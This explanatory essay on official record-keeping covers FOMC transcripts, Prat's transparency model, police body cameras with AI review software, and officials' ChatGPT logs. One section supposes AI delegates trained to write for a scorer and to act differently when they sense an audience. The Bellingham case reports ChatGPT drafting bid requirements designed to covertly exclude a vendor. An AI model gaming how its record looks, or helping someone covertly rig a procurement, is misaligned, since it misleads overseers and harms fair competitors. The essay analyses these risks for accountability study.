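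The committee stopped writing its detailed memoranda of discussion in 1976, the year Congress passed the Sunshine Act. The Act does not bind the committee, which follows broadly similar rules but meets in private. Staff continued to tape the meetings to help them write the minutes. Before recording over the tapes, they typed out a nearly verbatim text and put a copy in the archives. Members thought that staff used the tapes only for the minutes and then recorded over them.

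*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) describes how the existence of the Federal Reserve transcripts came to light. Congressman Henry Gonzalez was angry that sensitive information leaked to financial markets while the public learned little, and he pressed the Federal Reserve to disclose more. Most committee members learned that the transcripts existed on October 15, 1993, during a conference call to prepare for a House hearing. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, was at first evasive with Congress about them. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the existing transcripts once they were five years old, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

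Greenspan had told Congress that members try out ideas in meetings, drop many of them and change their minds as they listen. He warned that if they knew their half-formed thoughts would soon be public, the record could become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

### Testing Greenspan's warning

Hansen and colleagues used the discovery as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that changes one condition for reasons unrelated to what they are studying. Researchers can seldom observe how people talk when they think nobody is keeping a record, but here they had transcripts from before and after the members learned that one was being kept. The main comparison covers four years on each side of November 1993 and the 19 members serving at the time.

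Economists expected publication to have two opposite effects. A member who knows that outsiders will judge her work has reason to prepare better (the discipline effect). She also has reason not to stand out, because being the only one to make a mistake would hurt her reputation (the conformity effect).

To measure what members talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, without being given a list of subjects. Each topic is a set of weights over all the words in the transcripts, and each speech is a mixture of topics. If θ is a topic's share of a speech and β is a word's weight within that topic, the word's expected share of the speech is the sum of θ × β over all topics. In an invented example, a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade, and "price" makes up 5% of the words in the inflation topic and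 1% in the trade topic. "Price" would then be expected to make up 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 1% = 3.8% of the speech. The computer works backwards from the actual words to find the most plausible topics and shares. The researchers chose a version with 40 topics because those topics were easy to interpret.

They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually from material prepared over several weeks. In the second, the chairman proposes an interest rate and the others respond. This discussion is more spontaneous, and members are more tempted to agree with him.

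After 1993 the discussion of interest rates became more like a series of speeches. Members spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They also used many more figures. This fits Greenspan's forecast of a stiffer discussion, but the economy had also changed, and President Clinton was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds. Staff had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which could have removed short interruptions.

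### Newcomers and veterans

The researchers therefore compared members by experience. A newcomer still has to prove herself, whereas a veteran has a reputation already, so publication should affect the newcomer more. Changes in the economy or in editing should affect everyone in the room. For each measure, such as the number of questions, they estimated an equation of this form:

measure = member's usual level + level typical of that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience (counted only after the change)

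The coefficient φ measures how much the effect of each extra year working in the Federal Reserve system changed once members knew about the transcripts. For the number of figures a member mentioned in the economic discussion, φ was −0.21. A newcomer's count therefore rose by about four (20 × 0.21) relative to that of a colleague with 20 more years of experience. The average count had been about eight.

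The table gives this extra change for newcomers as a percentage of the average before November 1993, next to the average change for all members.

| Measure | Part of the meeting | All members | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures mentioned | Economy | +53% | +48% |
| Share of speech on data topics | Economy | No clear change | +24% |
| Figures mentioned | Interest rates | +45% | +78% |
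| Separate statements | Interest rates | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked | Interest rates | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | Interest rates | No clear change | +3.5% |

Relative to veterans, newcomers also covered a wider range of topics in the economic discussion than before. Hansen and colleagues see this, together with the extra figures, as a sign that newcomers had done more research. In the discussion of interest rates, newcomers covered fewer topics, asked fewer questions and agreed more, which the researchers attribute to conformity.

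One check weakens part of this evidence. The researchers repeated the analysis on the years before the discovery, as if the change had come in October 1990. A sound comparison should show little effect at a made-up date, and most measures showed no clear effect. But the estimated increase in newcomers' use of figures in the economic discussion was 47.5%, almost the same as the estimate for the real date. It was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers attributed it to noise. Its size is still a reason to put more weight on the data topics, where the estimate for the made-up date was a fall.

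### Why the researchers think discipline won

If newcomers prepared better but also held back their opinions, the committee could have ended up with more information or less. To find out which, Hansen and colleagues measured each member's influence by how closely other members' later topics resembled that member's own. Their method gives more weight to influence over influential members, much as Google's original page ranking gave more weight to links from important pages.

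Newcomers became more influential relative to veterans after 1993, both within a meeting and from one meeting to the next. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the following meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Greenspan's attention mattered most because other members could rarely, if ever, get a policy adopted if he opposed it. The researchers conclude that newcomers were contributing more information than before, and that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

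The argument is reasonable, but it depends on resemblance being a sign of influence. A newcomer who conformed by getting better at guessing what Greenspan cared about would also appear influential, because her topics would match his at the next meeting. The greater variety of newcomers' topics in the economic discussion is evidence against this reading but does not rule it out. Hansen and colleagues also do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved after 1993, only that members had different information when they made them.

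### Studies that disagree

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, had used the same event nine years earlier to ask whether publication made members more reluctant to disagree. Members often object in discussion and then vote with the chairman, so votes are a poor measure of dissent. Meade had therefore read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member wanted a higher rate than Greenspan proposed, a lower one or the same. Meade and Stasavage found that members voiced less dissent after 1993.

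Hansen and colleagues found no clear change in dissent across the whole committee. They found a small loss only when they compared newcomers with veterans. That difference had the same direction but was no longer statistically significant when they replaced their computer-based estimate of dissent with Meade and Stasavage's own record, or when they used 70 topics instead of 40. The shift towards long prepared speeches is better established than the loss of dissent.

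Woolley and Gardner (2017) measured reasoned argument by counting words that mark a premise or a conclusion. After controlling for economic conditions, the committee's chair and other factors, they found that publication had no independent effect on how often members used these words. They also found no significant effect on disagreement, which directly contradicts Meade and Stasavage.

The findings conflict partly because the teams counted different things. A prepared speech may contain as many words like "therefore" as a live argument, so this measure of reasoning could hold steady while real exchange declined. Woolley and Gardner did find fewer speakers per hundred words of transcript, which agrees with Hansen and colleagues. The disagreement over dissent is harder to explain. Woolley and Gardner identified dissent by computer over a longer period, while Meade read eight years of transcripts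 herself, and a careful reader may notice polite objections that a program misses.

### Disagreement outside the meeting

All of these studies are limited to what members said while the tape was running. In *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020) argue that governors now settle embarrassing disagreements before the meeting. Of the 208 dissenting votes that governors cast between 1957 and 2013, only 4 came after 1993, compared with 72 of the 241 cast by regional bank presidents. They also cite Cannon (2015), who found that governors cut back their comments after 1993 much more than presidents did.

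Governors work in the same buildings in Washington, so they can easily talk in private. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, recalled that in his early days on the board Greenspan visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. For this reason, Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the governors, and their main results became stronger. That suggests private talks did not produce their findings about newcomers, but it does not show that governors made their real arguments in the meetings. The fall in governors' dissents doesn't prove that those arguments moved to private talks, since other things also changed in those twenty years.

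The transcripts remain much more informative than the votes. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) reports that members disagree pervasively, even though the committee usually presents a united front, and that final decisions have followed the chair's preference far more closely than anyone else's. For a historian who wants to know why rates rose, much of the transcript may therefore matter less than what persuaded the chair, possibly in a private conversation before the meeting.

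Calomiris and Mamaysky, who think central banks should follow announced rules, also argue that neither Congress nor the public can use more disclosure to hold officials to account without a stated policy to compare decisions with. Even readers who do not favor such rules can see the difficulty, because the publication policy lets them read what officials said but does not require anyone to question those officials. It therefore lacks most of what Bovens requires for accountability.

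### When it is worse to see the decision

Twelve years before he and two co-authors published the study of the transcripts, Prat (2005) explained in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* why more information about an expert can lead to worse decisions. He distinguishes between seeing what the expert did and seeing how it turned out. His numerical example is abstract, but it works equally well with an invented bank regulator.

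The regulator employs an adviser to report whether each bank is failing or sound. Half the banks are failing. A strong adviser always recognises a failing bank but can only guess about a sound one, while a weak adviser guesses about both. The two kinds are equally common, and the adviser doesn't know which she is. She wants the regulator to think she is strong.

Suppose she reports what she believes about eight banks, four of which are failing. She will be right about three of the failing banks on average (all four if she is strong, two if she is weak) and two of the four sound ones, for a total of five out of eight.

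If the regulator learns only whether each report was right, the person reporting has an incentive to be honest. Her reputation depends on being right, so she should make the report most likely to be correct.

If the regulator also sees the report and assumes that she is honest, he will calculate the probability that she is strong as follows.

| | Bank was failing | Bank was sound |
|---|---|---|
| She reported "failing" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
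| She reported "sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

A strong adviser never misses a failing bank, so an adviser who misses one must be weak. A false alarm doesn't count against her, because both kinds of adviser guess about sound banks. She therefore does best to report "failing" every time, even when she believes the bank is sound. The regulator will realize this and ignore her reports. She is now right about four out of eight banks instead of five, and he learns nothing about her ability, because strong and weak advisers report the same thing.

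Observing the decision is not always harmful. It does harm in the example because one answer is much stronger evidence of skill than the other. If a strong adviser could also recognise sound banks at least three-quarters of the time, advisers would still report honestly and the regulator would benefit from seeing their reports. In Prat's model, the adviser also receives her information without effort, so the model describes the conformity effect but not the discipline effect. Hansen and colleagues found signs of both.

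### Delay as a compromise

Prat shows that a decision is safer to disclose when people are more likely to see its results, because an expert who might be proved wrong is less inclined to say whatever sounds clever. He concludes that officials' decisions should not become public before their consequences do. His example is Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law but does not let citizens obtain information about a decision until the government has carried it out.

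The Federal Reserve's five-year delay fits this advice, since by then readers can usually see what happened to prices and jobs. The delay also keeps the discussion from moving markets, but it does not remove the incentive to conform. In the example of the banks, the regulator saw the outcome of every report, and the adviser still had reason to mislead him. The committee's members changed how they spoke even though nobody would read their words for five years. A longer delay would probably weaken this effect, but more of the speakers would have left office before anyone could ask them about what they said.

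The Bank of England instead split its rate-setting committee's meetings into a day of free debate and a day on which members read prepared statements. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day after eight years, but not of the first. Hansen and colleagues approve of this arrangement because publication can improve the prepared statements while the debate stays private. It does, however, leave the public without a transcript of the discussion in which members change one another's minds.

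### Agents trained on how their records look

Training can give an AI delegate an incentive similar to that of a person protecting a career. Developers commonly score a language model's output and adjust the model to make high-scoring output more likely. If they score only whether a decision turned out right, the model is in the position of the adviser whose reports the regulator cannot see. Scoring how the record reads as well may reward whatever looks skilful to the person or program doing the scoring.

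In the heating-grant case, a scorer might be impressed by a delegate that spots undeclared income and barely notice one that correctly approves an ordinary application. Training would then favour refusals with careful arithmetic, making the decisions worse even as their records looked more thorough.

Delaying publication of an AI delegate's logs would do little to change how it behaves. Members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) changed their behaviour because they could imagine future readers, but training has already shaped the model before it handles its first application. Publishing its logs five years later affects its behaviour only if it has learned to respond to signs of an audience, or if someone uses the logs to train or choose its successor. An agency buying a delegate would learn more by asking the supplier which parts of the record counted towards the model's score in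 training.

The evidence for discipline applies less well to AI delegates. When a new committee member quotes more figures, she has probably spent hours finding them, so they are some evidence of her preparation. A language model can produce figures with almost no work. A reviewer would do better to check the action log to see whether the delegate opened the wage database before it cited a wage.

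Experiments are much easier with AI delegates than with the Federal Reserve, which could surprise its members only once with the news that their meetings had been transcribed. A county could run the same thousand applications through a delegate twice, telling it in one set of runs that auditors will read its reasoning, and compare the number of refusals. A difference would show that the delegate responds to the prospect of an audience. Even if the numbers matched, training might have taught the delegate to write for a scorer in every run, whether or not it was told about auditors.

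## A continuous record of officials at work: police body cameras

Police body cameras extended recording from the few rooms covered by Nixon's and the Federal Reserve's recorders to the daily work of ordinary officials. A body camera is a small video and audio recorder that an officer wears on clothing or glasses, pointed outward to record what happens in front of her. Depending on the department, she switches it on or it starts automatically, and many models also save a short stretch of footage from just before recording began.

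American police departments adopted body cameras quickly after an officer in Ferguson, Missouri, killed Michael Brown in 2014. Campaigners hoped that officers would use less force on camera and that footage would settle disputes about what happened. By 2016, 80% of agencies with at least 500 full-time officers had adopted body cameras, according to *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, a review of police reforms by Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025).

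In Washington, DC, officers must start recording as soon as a call comes in, or when they begin any action on their own initiative. Recording is therefore the default, which makes the camera the closest human counterpart to an AI delegate's log. But an officer knows about her camera and may behave differently because of it, whereas an AI delegate may have no information about whether anyone keeps its log. The camera also records only words and actions, not anything like a chain of thought, even an unreliable one.

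### The Washington trial

The largest test of whether cameras change behaviour took place in Washington as the city was equipping its police with them. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2019) covered 2,224 officers. The researchers grouped officers with similar backgrounds within each police district, then randomly assigned cameras within each group. In total, 1,189 officers got a camera and 1,035 did not. Yokum and Ravishankar worked in the city government, and the Laura and John Arnold Foundation helped pay for the study. The researchers published their analysis plan before they obtained the results, so they could not choose whichever comparison looked best afterwards.

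The researchers counted uses of force, civilian complaints, arrests, tickets and prosecutions over at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each and officers without them uploaded 14, but the two groups' conduct hardly differed. The table gives the estimated effect of cameras per 1,000 officers per year, with approximate ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors.

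| Outcome | Estimated effect | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of force | +74 | −97 to +245 |
| Civilian complaints | +57 | −23 to +137 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | −128 | −671 to +415 |

Every range includes zero. The trial cannot exclude a modest fall in the use of force, but the best estimate is a small rise.

Yokum and colleagues considered several reasons they might have missed a real effect. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have restrained both groups. But force and complaints showed no change across the department after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have had the same effect as body cameras, so the researchers looked separately at night-time, when fewer other cameras are running, and again found no effect. Officers also rarely left their cameras off. On 98% of days in 2016, the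 department averaged at least one video per call attended by an officer with a camera.

The figures for force came from officers' own reports, so they could hide a real fall if officers with cameras reported shoves they would otherwise have left out. However, Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force almost unchanged. The simplest explanation for the small change may be that people forget about the camera. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies in which most members of the public could not remember whether the officer they met had been wearing one.

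### Why an earlier trial looked better

The result surprised many people because of a 2012 trial in Rialto, California. Inlander's *A Big Test of Police Body Cameras Defies Expectations* reported that the trial had been the most commonly cited study of body cameras and had suggested that they calmed encounters. The Rialto researchers assigned cameras to shifts instead of to officers, so the same officer might work some shifts with a camera and others without, and habits formed with the camera could carry over. Carry-over usually makes an effect look smaller, though, so it does not explain why Rialto's looked larger.

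Some researchers think the difference depends on who decides when to record. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to research, describes ten trials in eight police departments that together showed no significant effect on officers' use of force. The trial rules left officers no choice about recording, but some commanders let them choose anyway, and the researchers concluded that this discretion accounted for increases in force. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments strictly limit discretion, though they want more evidence. An officer who can choose when to record can leave out the encounters in which a camera might have restrained her. Discretion cannot be the whole explanation, because Washington had a strict rule and officers mostly obeyed it.

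The effect of cameras may also depend on how officers behaved beforehand, since cameras can prevent more where officers often use avoidable force. Jefferys and colleagues mention that departments that adopted cameras early may have differed from those that adopted them later. Washington offers a partial test, since its seven districts had very different rates of force and complaints before the cameras, and the researchers found small, insignificant effects in all seven. But all seven belong to one department, so a badly run department elsewhere might still respond differently.

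The reviews suggest any average effect on force is small. Lum and colleagues combined 30 studies and estimated that cameras reduced force by 6.8%, with a 95% range from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Complaints fell by 16.6%, with a 95% range that only just excluded zero. They may have fallen because officers behaved better, or because people with a weak case kept quiet when they knew there was a recording. The 2025 review by Jefferys and colleagues found falls of 11% in force and 18% in complaints, neither statistically significant, but it covers reforms of every kind, and only 10 of its 18 studies concern cameras.

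The body-camera studies are better evidence about the people around an AI delegate than about the delegate itself, because none of them tests how a language model behaves when someone is watching. A county that logs everything should not assume that the officials who write the delegate's instructions will take more care just because a log exists.

### Where the officer's reasons are

An officer who uses force normally explains her reasons in a written report, so investigators need the report as well as the footage. Most departments let her watch the footage before she writes the report. According to Anderson (2025), lawyers, researchers and civil-liberties groups object to this practice because it may alter her account and even her memory. Anderson cites an experiment in which people who watched footage revised their reports to include only details that the camera had captured.

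An officer's own account is most useful where it goes beyond the video, such as when she describes a movement outside the frame that made her reach for her gun. If she writes her report to match the footage, investigators lose their only independent source about her thinking. Similarly, if a county gave an AI delegate the log before asking it to explain a refusal, the explanation would probably fit the log whether or not it was true.

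### Footage that nobody watches

In the Washington trial, the 1,189 officers with cameras recorded about 145,000 hours of footage a year, or about 120 hours each. Watching all of it once would take more than 70 people working full time. Michael White, a criminologist at Arizona State University, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that police, prosecutors and communities often review less than 5% of the footage.

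This may help explain the weak results. Cameras are supposed to improve officers' behavior because somebody might see what they do, and an officer who knows that nobody watches the footage has little reason to change. The studies in Lum and colleagues' review compared officers who wore cameras with officers who did not. They did not test whether it matters if supervisors watch the footage, so they provide little evidence of what regular review could achieve.

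Police departments usually review a particular video because of a complaint, an injury or a lawsuit. An AI delegate's logs would be easier for a county to search than video because they are already text, but someone would still have to decide what to search for and read the results. Applicants who were refused a heating grant and never complained would be as easy to overlook as people who never complain about a traffic stop.

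### Who can release a video

The police department normally holds the footage, and state law determines whether anyone else can get it. California and North Carolina have taken nearly opposite approaches.

In 2018, California passed a law on recordings of "critical incidents", in which an officer fires at someone or uses force that causes death or great bodily injury. Anyone can request these recordings under the state's public-records law. The department can delay release for up to 45 days if disclosure would substantially interfere with an investigation, and it must meet stricter tests to delay longer. The law does not cover footage of ordinary traffic stops, for which a department can often claim the general exemption for investigation files.

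North Carolina removed police recordings from its public-records law in 2016. A person who appears in a video can ask the department to see it, but anyone who wants a copy needs a court order. The judge considers, among other things, whether release would serve a compelling public interest and whether it would harm an investigation. A reporter who wants video of a police shooting therefore has to go to court, rather than wait for a deadline to pass as she could in California.

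A state could adapt California's rule to AI delegates by requiring release of the log, with private details removed, whenever a delegate's decision led to a serious harm that the law defined in advance. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a law review article on software that analyses police video, goes further and argues that footage should be "civic data" belonging to the public instead of the police.

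### Software that reviews everything

The software, made by the company Truleo, transcribes the audio from every video and rates the officer's language. It flags insults, threats and profanity, and gives credit for polite explanations. It does not account for tone or force.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (Adams, McLean and Alpert, 2026) reports randomised trials in two large agencies. In one, which was under court-ordered reform, officers had significantly fewer interactions that the software rated as substandard. In the other, officers had more interactions that it rated as highly professional. The researchers call their findings "mixed but positive". The evidence would be stronger if both agencies had improved on the same measure.

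*Report unprofessionalism declined when Colo PD used AI to review bodycams* (Denver Post, 2024) gives more detail from a preliminary summary that the newspaper obtained. The agency under reform was the police department of Aurora, Colorado, where the trial covered 220 officers and 124,443 videos over the second half of 2023. Some officers could look up their own scores, others heard about theirs from a supervisor, and a control group got no feedback. Unprofessional incidents fell from the starting rate by 48% among officers who checked their own scores and by 67% among those who heard from a supervisor. The summary did not give the change in the control group, so these percentages do not show how much of the fall the software caused. In the second agency, the sheriff's department of Richland County, South Carolina, highly professional interactions rose by 82% among 180 officers.

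Researchers at the University of South Carolina and Clemson University ran the trials. Aurora paid Truleo $250,000 for a year's service, but the Denver Post does not report who funded the research. Aurora began using the software under an interim police chief who had once advised the company. He left in January 2024, and the city let the contract lapse in March, citing inaccurate transcriptions among other problems.

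NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reports that the scoring software gives officers points for using more than 25 words to explain something, and that some officers told the researchers they were deliberately playing by the software's rules. When officers talk to raise their scores, a high score is weaker evidence of good policing, though drivers may still appreciate the explanation.

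A trial in Arizona measured force and complaints as well as the software's own ratings. Led by White and Aili Malm, it randomly assigned just under 100 officers in two small departments to work with or without Truleo for six months. According to *AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, those with the software got more high ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Force fell significantly in one department. It also fell in some analyses that combined the two, but that result was sensitive to corrections for the number of comparisons made. Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation that paid for the trial, discloses that it has also funded Truleo and towns that wanted to use its tools, which is a reason to want a larger trial with a different funder.

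Officers can also stop a department from reviewing its own footage. Seattle's police tried the review software Truleo without telling the union, whose president called it spying, and dropped it in early 2023 after press reports. Later that year, the police chief in Vallejo, California, ended a similar programme under union pressure, as Open Vallejo reported. The officials whose prompts appear in an AI delegate's log may well have a union too, and it could oppose review of the log.

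### Review under a court's supervision

New York is an example of software being used for an outside authority. In 2013 a federal court ruled that the city's police were stopping and frisking people unconstitutionally. The court appointed a monitor, required body cameras and in 2021 approved a study of the footage. For *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026) used software to transcribe the audio and look for patterns in what officers said.

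The researchers first tested whether software could recognise a stop that legally requires reasonable suspicion. It was reliable enough to choose videos for people to check. They expect wider use to uncover many stops that officers never reported, which a monitor relying on the officers' paperwork would miss.

The second test concerned searches for which police need a person's consent. The department's guide suggests a request that includes the words "search" and "consent" and a question to confirm that the person agrees. Officers said "search" in about 46% of these encounters and "consent" in about 13%. All three elements appeared in only 3.2%. The study also found that officers used more commands and profanity with Black and Hispanic people than with white people.

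These measures are more useful for accountability than a general professionalism score because each relates to a legal duty or a written instruction, and the court, a forum in Bovens's sense, can order the department to change. But the software can only analyse what people said aloud. To judge whether an officer had reasonable suspicion before she spoke, somebody still has to ask her what she had noticed.

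## Officials' chatbot transcripts under public-records law

Officials who consult a chatbot type out some of the thinking that a body camera cannot capture. They describe what they want, complain about a draft and ask questions they might not put to a colleague. The chatbot company usually saves the exchange to the user's account. More than 40% of public-sector employees in the United States used AI tools such as ChatGPT at work in 2025, according to Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), so many of these transcripts must exist.

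In every case below, officials used AI as an assistant. A person or a council made the decision, and the AI had no authority to act. The transcripts are still the best available evidence of how public-records law treats exchanges with a language model and of what outsiders learn from reading them.

### One city manager's 1,974 sessions

Steven Hsieh, reporting for Transformer on how local governments use chatbots to write laws, sent more than 150 requests for transcripts to more than 120 governments. Some refused, citing legal privileges. Many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, since 2014, sent his whole ChatGPT history, which contained 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026.

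Kingsland has about 20,000 residents and a small staff, so Spell often does work that a larger city would give to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. He used the free version of ChatGPT. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which retells Hsieh's findings, reports that Spell went from a few sessions a week in 2024 to several chats almost every weekday by spring 2025.

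An export includes only what is still in the account, so it would not show any sessions Spell had deleted. But he handed over material that embarrassed him, so he probably did not pick out only the flattering parts.

### The data-centre ordinance

In late 2025 Spell heard that a data centre might be coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that another Georgia county, DeKalb, was considering. On December 23 he gave them to ChatGPT with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia", and had a draft in less than a minute. Transformer credits ChatGPT with writing and editing most of the final text, including the preamble and the rules on testing generators, but Tom's Hardware traces the noise limits and the rule on recirculating cooling water to DeKalb's draft.

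The council adopted the ordinance 3–0 on March 9, 2026, with one member absent. Before the vote, one member praised the work and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

Parts of the ordinance did not fit Kingsland. It allowed the largest data centres only in "Light Industrial and Heavy Industrial" districts, but the city's code reportedly has no Heavy Industrial district. It also let the city manager approve an alternative cooling system, although Kingsland normally leaves such approvals to its planning commission or council.

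Eleven days after the vote, businessman Kirk Tovey applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. The commander of a nearby naval submarine base asked the city to put the application aside, citing groundwater, the electricity grid and dredging. At a meeting in April, Emily Floore, who runs the environmental group St. Marys Riverkeeper, told Spell that the council had skipped the public hearing that Georgia law requires before a zoning decision. Spell wrote her a follow-up email, softened it, and asked ChatGPT to reword it "without sound like we broke the law".

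On May 4 Tovey withdrew his application and the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) reported that Spell apologised in the public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight". ChatGPT had drafted the apology, and Spell had asked it whether the text looked AI-created. A week later the council went further, repealing the ordinance by four votes to none and no longer accepting data-centre applications for 365 days.

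The transcripts played no part in the repeal, because Hsieh did not ask for them until the autumn. Floore knew the rule on hearings and raised the missing hearing without them, which helped bring about the repeal. The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026), a local news report from early May, had already mentioned criticism that the March vote might have broken state law on public meetings.

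Readers of the transcripts learned who had written the ordinance and that Spell was worried about how his email would look. They cannot tell from the prompt whether he thought the city had broken the law. He may have wanted to hide a violation, or to avoid seeming to admit one he did not believe had happened. He told Transformer that a hearing may not have been necessary, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code.

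### What council minutes leave out

Minutes normally record a motion, the votes and the result. Hsieh could compare the text Kingsland's council adopted with the chatbot session that produced it.

| Measure | What Spell asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy on pregnant workers, April 2024 | A policy to comply with the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act | ChatGPT wrote it in about 15 seconds |
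| Policy under Title VI, a federal anti-discrimination law, November 2025 | "Write a Title VI policy for the City of Kingsland" | Council members passed it 4–0 within four days |
| Rules on water backflow, October 2025 | An ordinance, in one sentence | The council approved the ordinance and its fees almost word for word two weeks later |

The backflow rules, which concern used water running back into the drinking supply, are the most revealing of the three. After writing a first version, ChatGPT offered a fully formatted ordinance, and Spell answered "yes" 40 seconds later. It then offered a resolution setting fees and, after that, a guide to putting the rules into effect, and he said yes to both. The conversation lasted three minutes, according to *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT* in Uruguay's El País. Council minutes could show that members approved a set of fees, but not that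 ChatGPT had suggested a separate fee resolution.

Hsieh asked Brian Gaddy, the city's water superintendent, about those fees. Gaddy had read the ordinance before it went to the council. He did not recognise its $50 inspection fee, and he said the $25 annual charge for registering each device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it only once.

Spell could not always explain what the city had adopted. An ordinance on small houses required them to stand about 500 feet from existing single-family neighbourhoods, and he could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had chosen the distance. When Hsieh asked the reason for a decision in a resolution that halted apartment building, Spell told him that he would have to ask GPT. El País objects that fees, distances and the powers of officials are political decisions, not matters of wording, and that someone in government should be able to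 explain them. The objection is fair, and it applied before chatbots too. Small cities have long borrowed ordinances from one another, and a manager who copied a 500-foot rule from another city might not have known its reason either, though he could have called that city to ask.

### "Every single ordinance does get human review"

When Transformer showed Spell evidence that ChatGPT had written entire ordinances, he replied, "It may look that way, but every single ordinance does get human review." He also said ChatGPT was not running the city.

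The transcripts cannot disprove this, because most review would happen outside the chatbot, on paper or in conversation. Gaddy confirms that he read the backflow ordinance. Spell spent at most 40 seconds on the first version before answering "yes" to a fuller one, but he had two weeks to read the result. However, a wrong fee and a reportedly non-existent zoning district both reached the council and passed, which counts against the reply. People probably read the ordinances without checking where each number came from. The council member who admired the data-centre ordinance seems to have assumed that somebody had done the research, an assumption that discourages questions.

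A dated note from Gaddy listing what he had checked would have been better evidence of review than any number of chat sessions. A city that wants its records to prove human review has to record the review as well as the drafting.

Transformer presents the sessions as an example of how AI can gradually erode human judgement. Spell's growing use of ChatGPT and his string of "yes" replies fit that description. But he is one official in an understaffed city. Of the officials at more than 120 local governments, only he released everything, so nobody knows whether the others check more or less carefully than he does.

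### Bellingham and Everett

In Washington State, by contrast, a reporter obtained transcripts from many employees at once. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes requests to nearly a dozen cities for two years of ChatGPT logs. Bellingham and Everett responded fastest and most fully, with thousands of pages covering almost every department. Seattle was sending its logs in instalments.

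Most of the pages show employees doing routine work, such as fixing computer code, formatting spreadsheets and softening emails. Both cities also sent out text without disclosing that ChatGPT had written it. In a letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation, about half the sentences matched ChatGPT's output fully or partly. Everett's mayor urged a congressman to co-sponsor a bill on police drones in a letter that ChatGPT generated entirely from a three-sentence prompt. Everett had told its staff in July 2024 to label AI-generated material that it released to outside audiences for policy decisions, but Sanford found several unlabelled examples from after that date.

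The Everett logs also show employees checking ChatGPT's output. A planner asked it to sort public comments on the city's development plan, and it said a group of 29 comments raised "significant concerns" about rapid growth. The planner read them, found that they mostly favoured more housing, and told ChatGPT so. Another employee caught it making unsupported claims about housing costs for different racial groups. The council later approved a plan containing large paragraphs of ChatGPT's text, and Sanford reports no apparent factual errors in the published version. Because some of this review took place in the chat, the public can see it in the logs, which are stronger evidence than a later assurance that someone checked the output.

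The logs contained much that had little to do with government. Employees asked for help with job applications, a college essay and an invitation to a birthday party. Others described a colleague's poor performance or pasted in an email from an elderly resident who could not pay his utility bill. The cities redacted some confidential material, such as details of a police investigation, and the reporters chose not to name individual staff. Someone has to remove such details before a full record of officials' chats can safely become public, and this takes longer as the record grows.

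### The vendor that a requirement was meant to exclude

One ChatGPT log from Bellingham led to an official inquiry. In January 2025 the city put an employee in charge of replacing its utility-billing software, which handles more than 400,000 payments a year. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to ‘exclude’ vendor from city contract* reports that staff watched demonstrations by five companies and narrowed the choice to VertexOne and Origin SmartCity. After a second round, the employee wrote to a colleague that everyone strongly preferred VertexOne's technology.

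State law generally requires a city to invite competing proposals before it awards such a contract. The employee drafted an email to the purchasing manager complaining that this would mean "jumping through hoops", and had ChatGPT make the line more respectful. The employee also asked whether Bellingham could use the city of Kent's contract with VertexOne instead, and the purchasing manager said no.

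The employee then used ChatGPT to prepare the request for proposals and a list of requirements for bidders. In one prompt, the employee asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT suggested five and explained how they would favour VertexOne. Two went into the final list word for word. One required a fully managed, cloud-based service, and the other required a long-term support plan and at least ten years of financial viability. ChatGPT wrote that the second would count against Origin SmartCity because the company concentrated on newer technology. The employee also asked for a requirement that would "exclude" Origin SmartCity "without explicitly saying so".

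Thirteen companies applied. A city committee ranked VertexOne first and Origin SmartCity second, and VertexOne won a five-year contract worth $2.7 million. Its bid was $1 million higher than its rival's.

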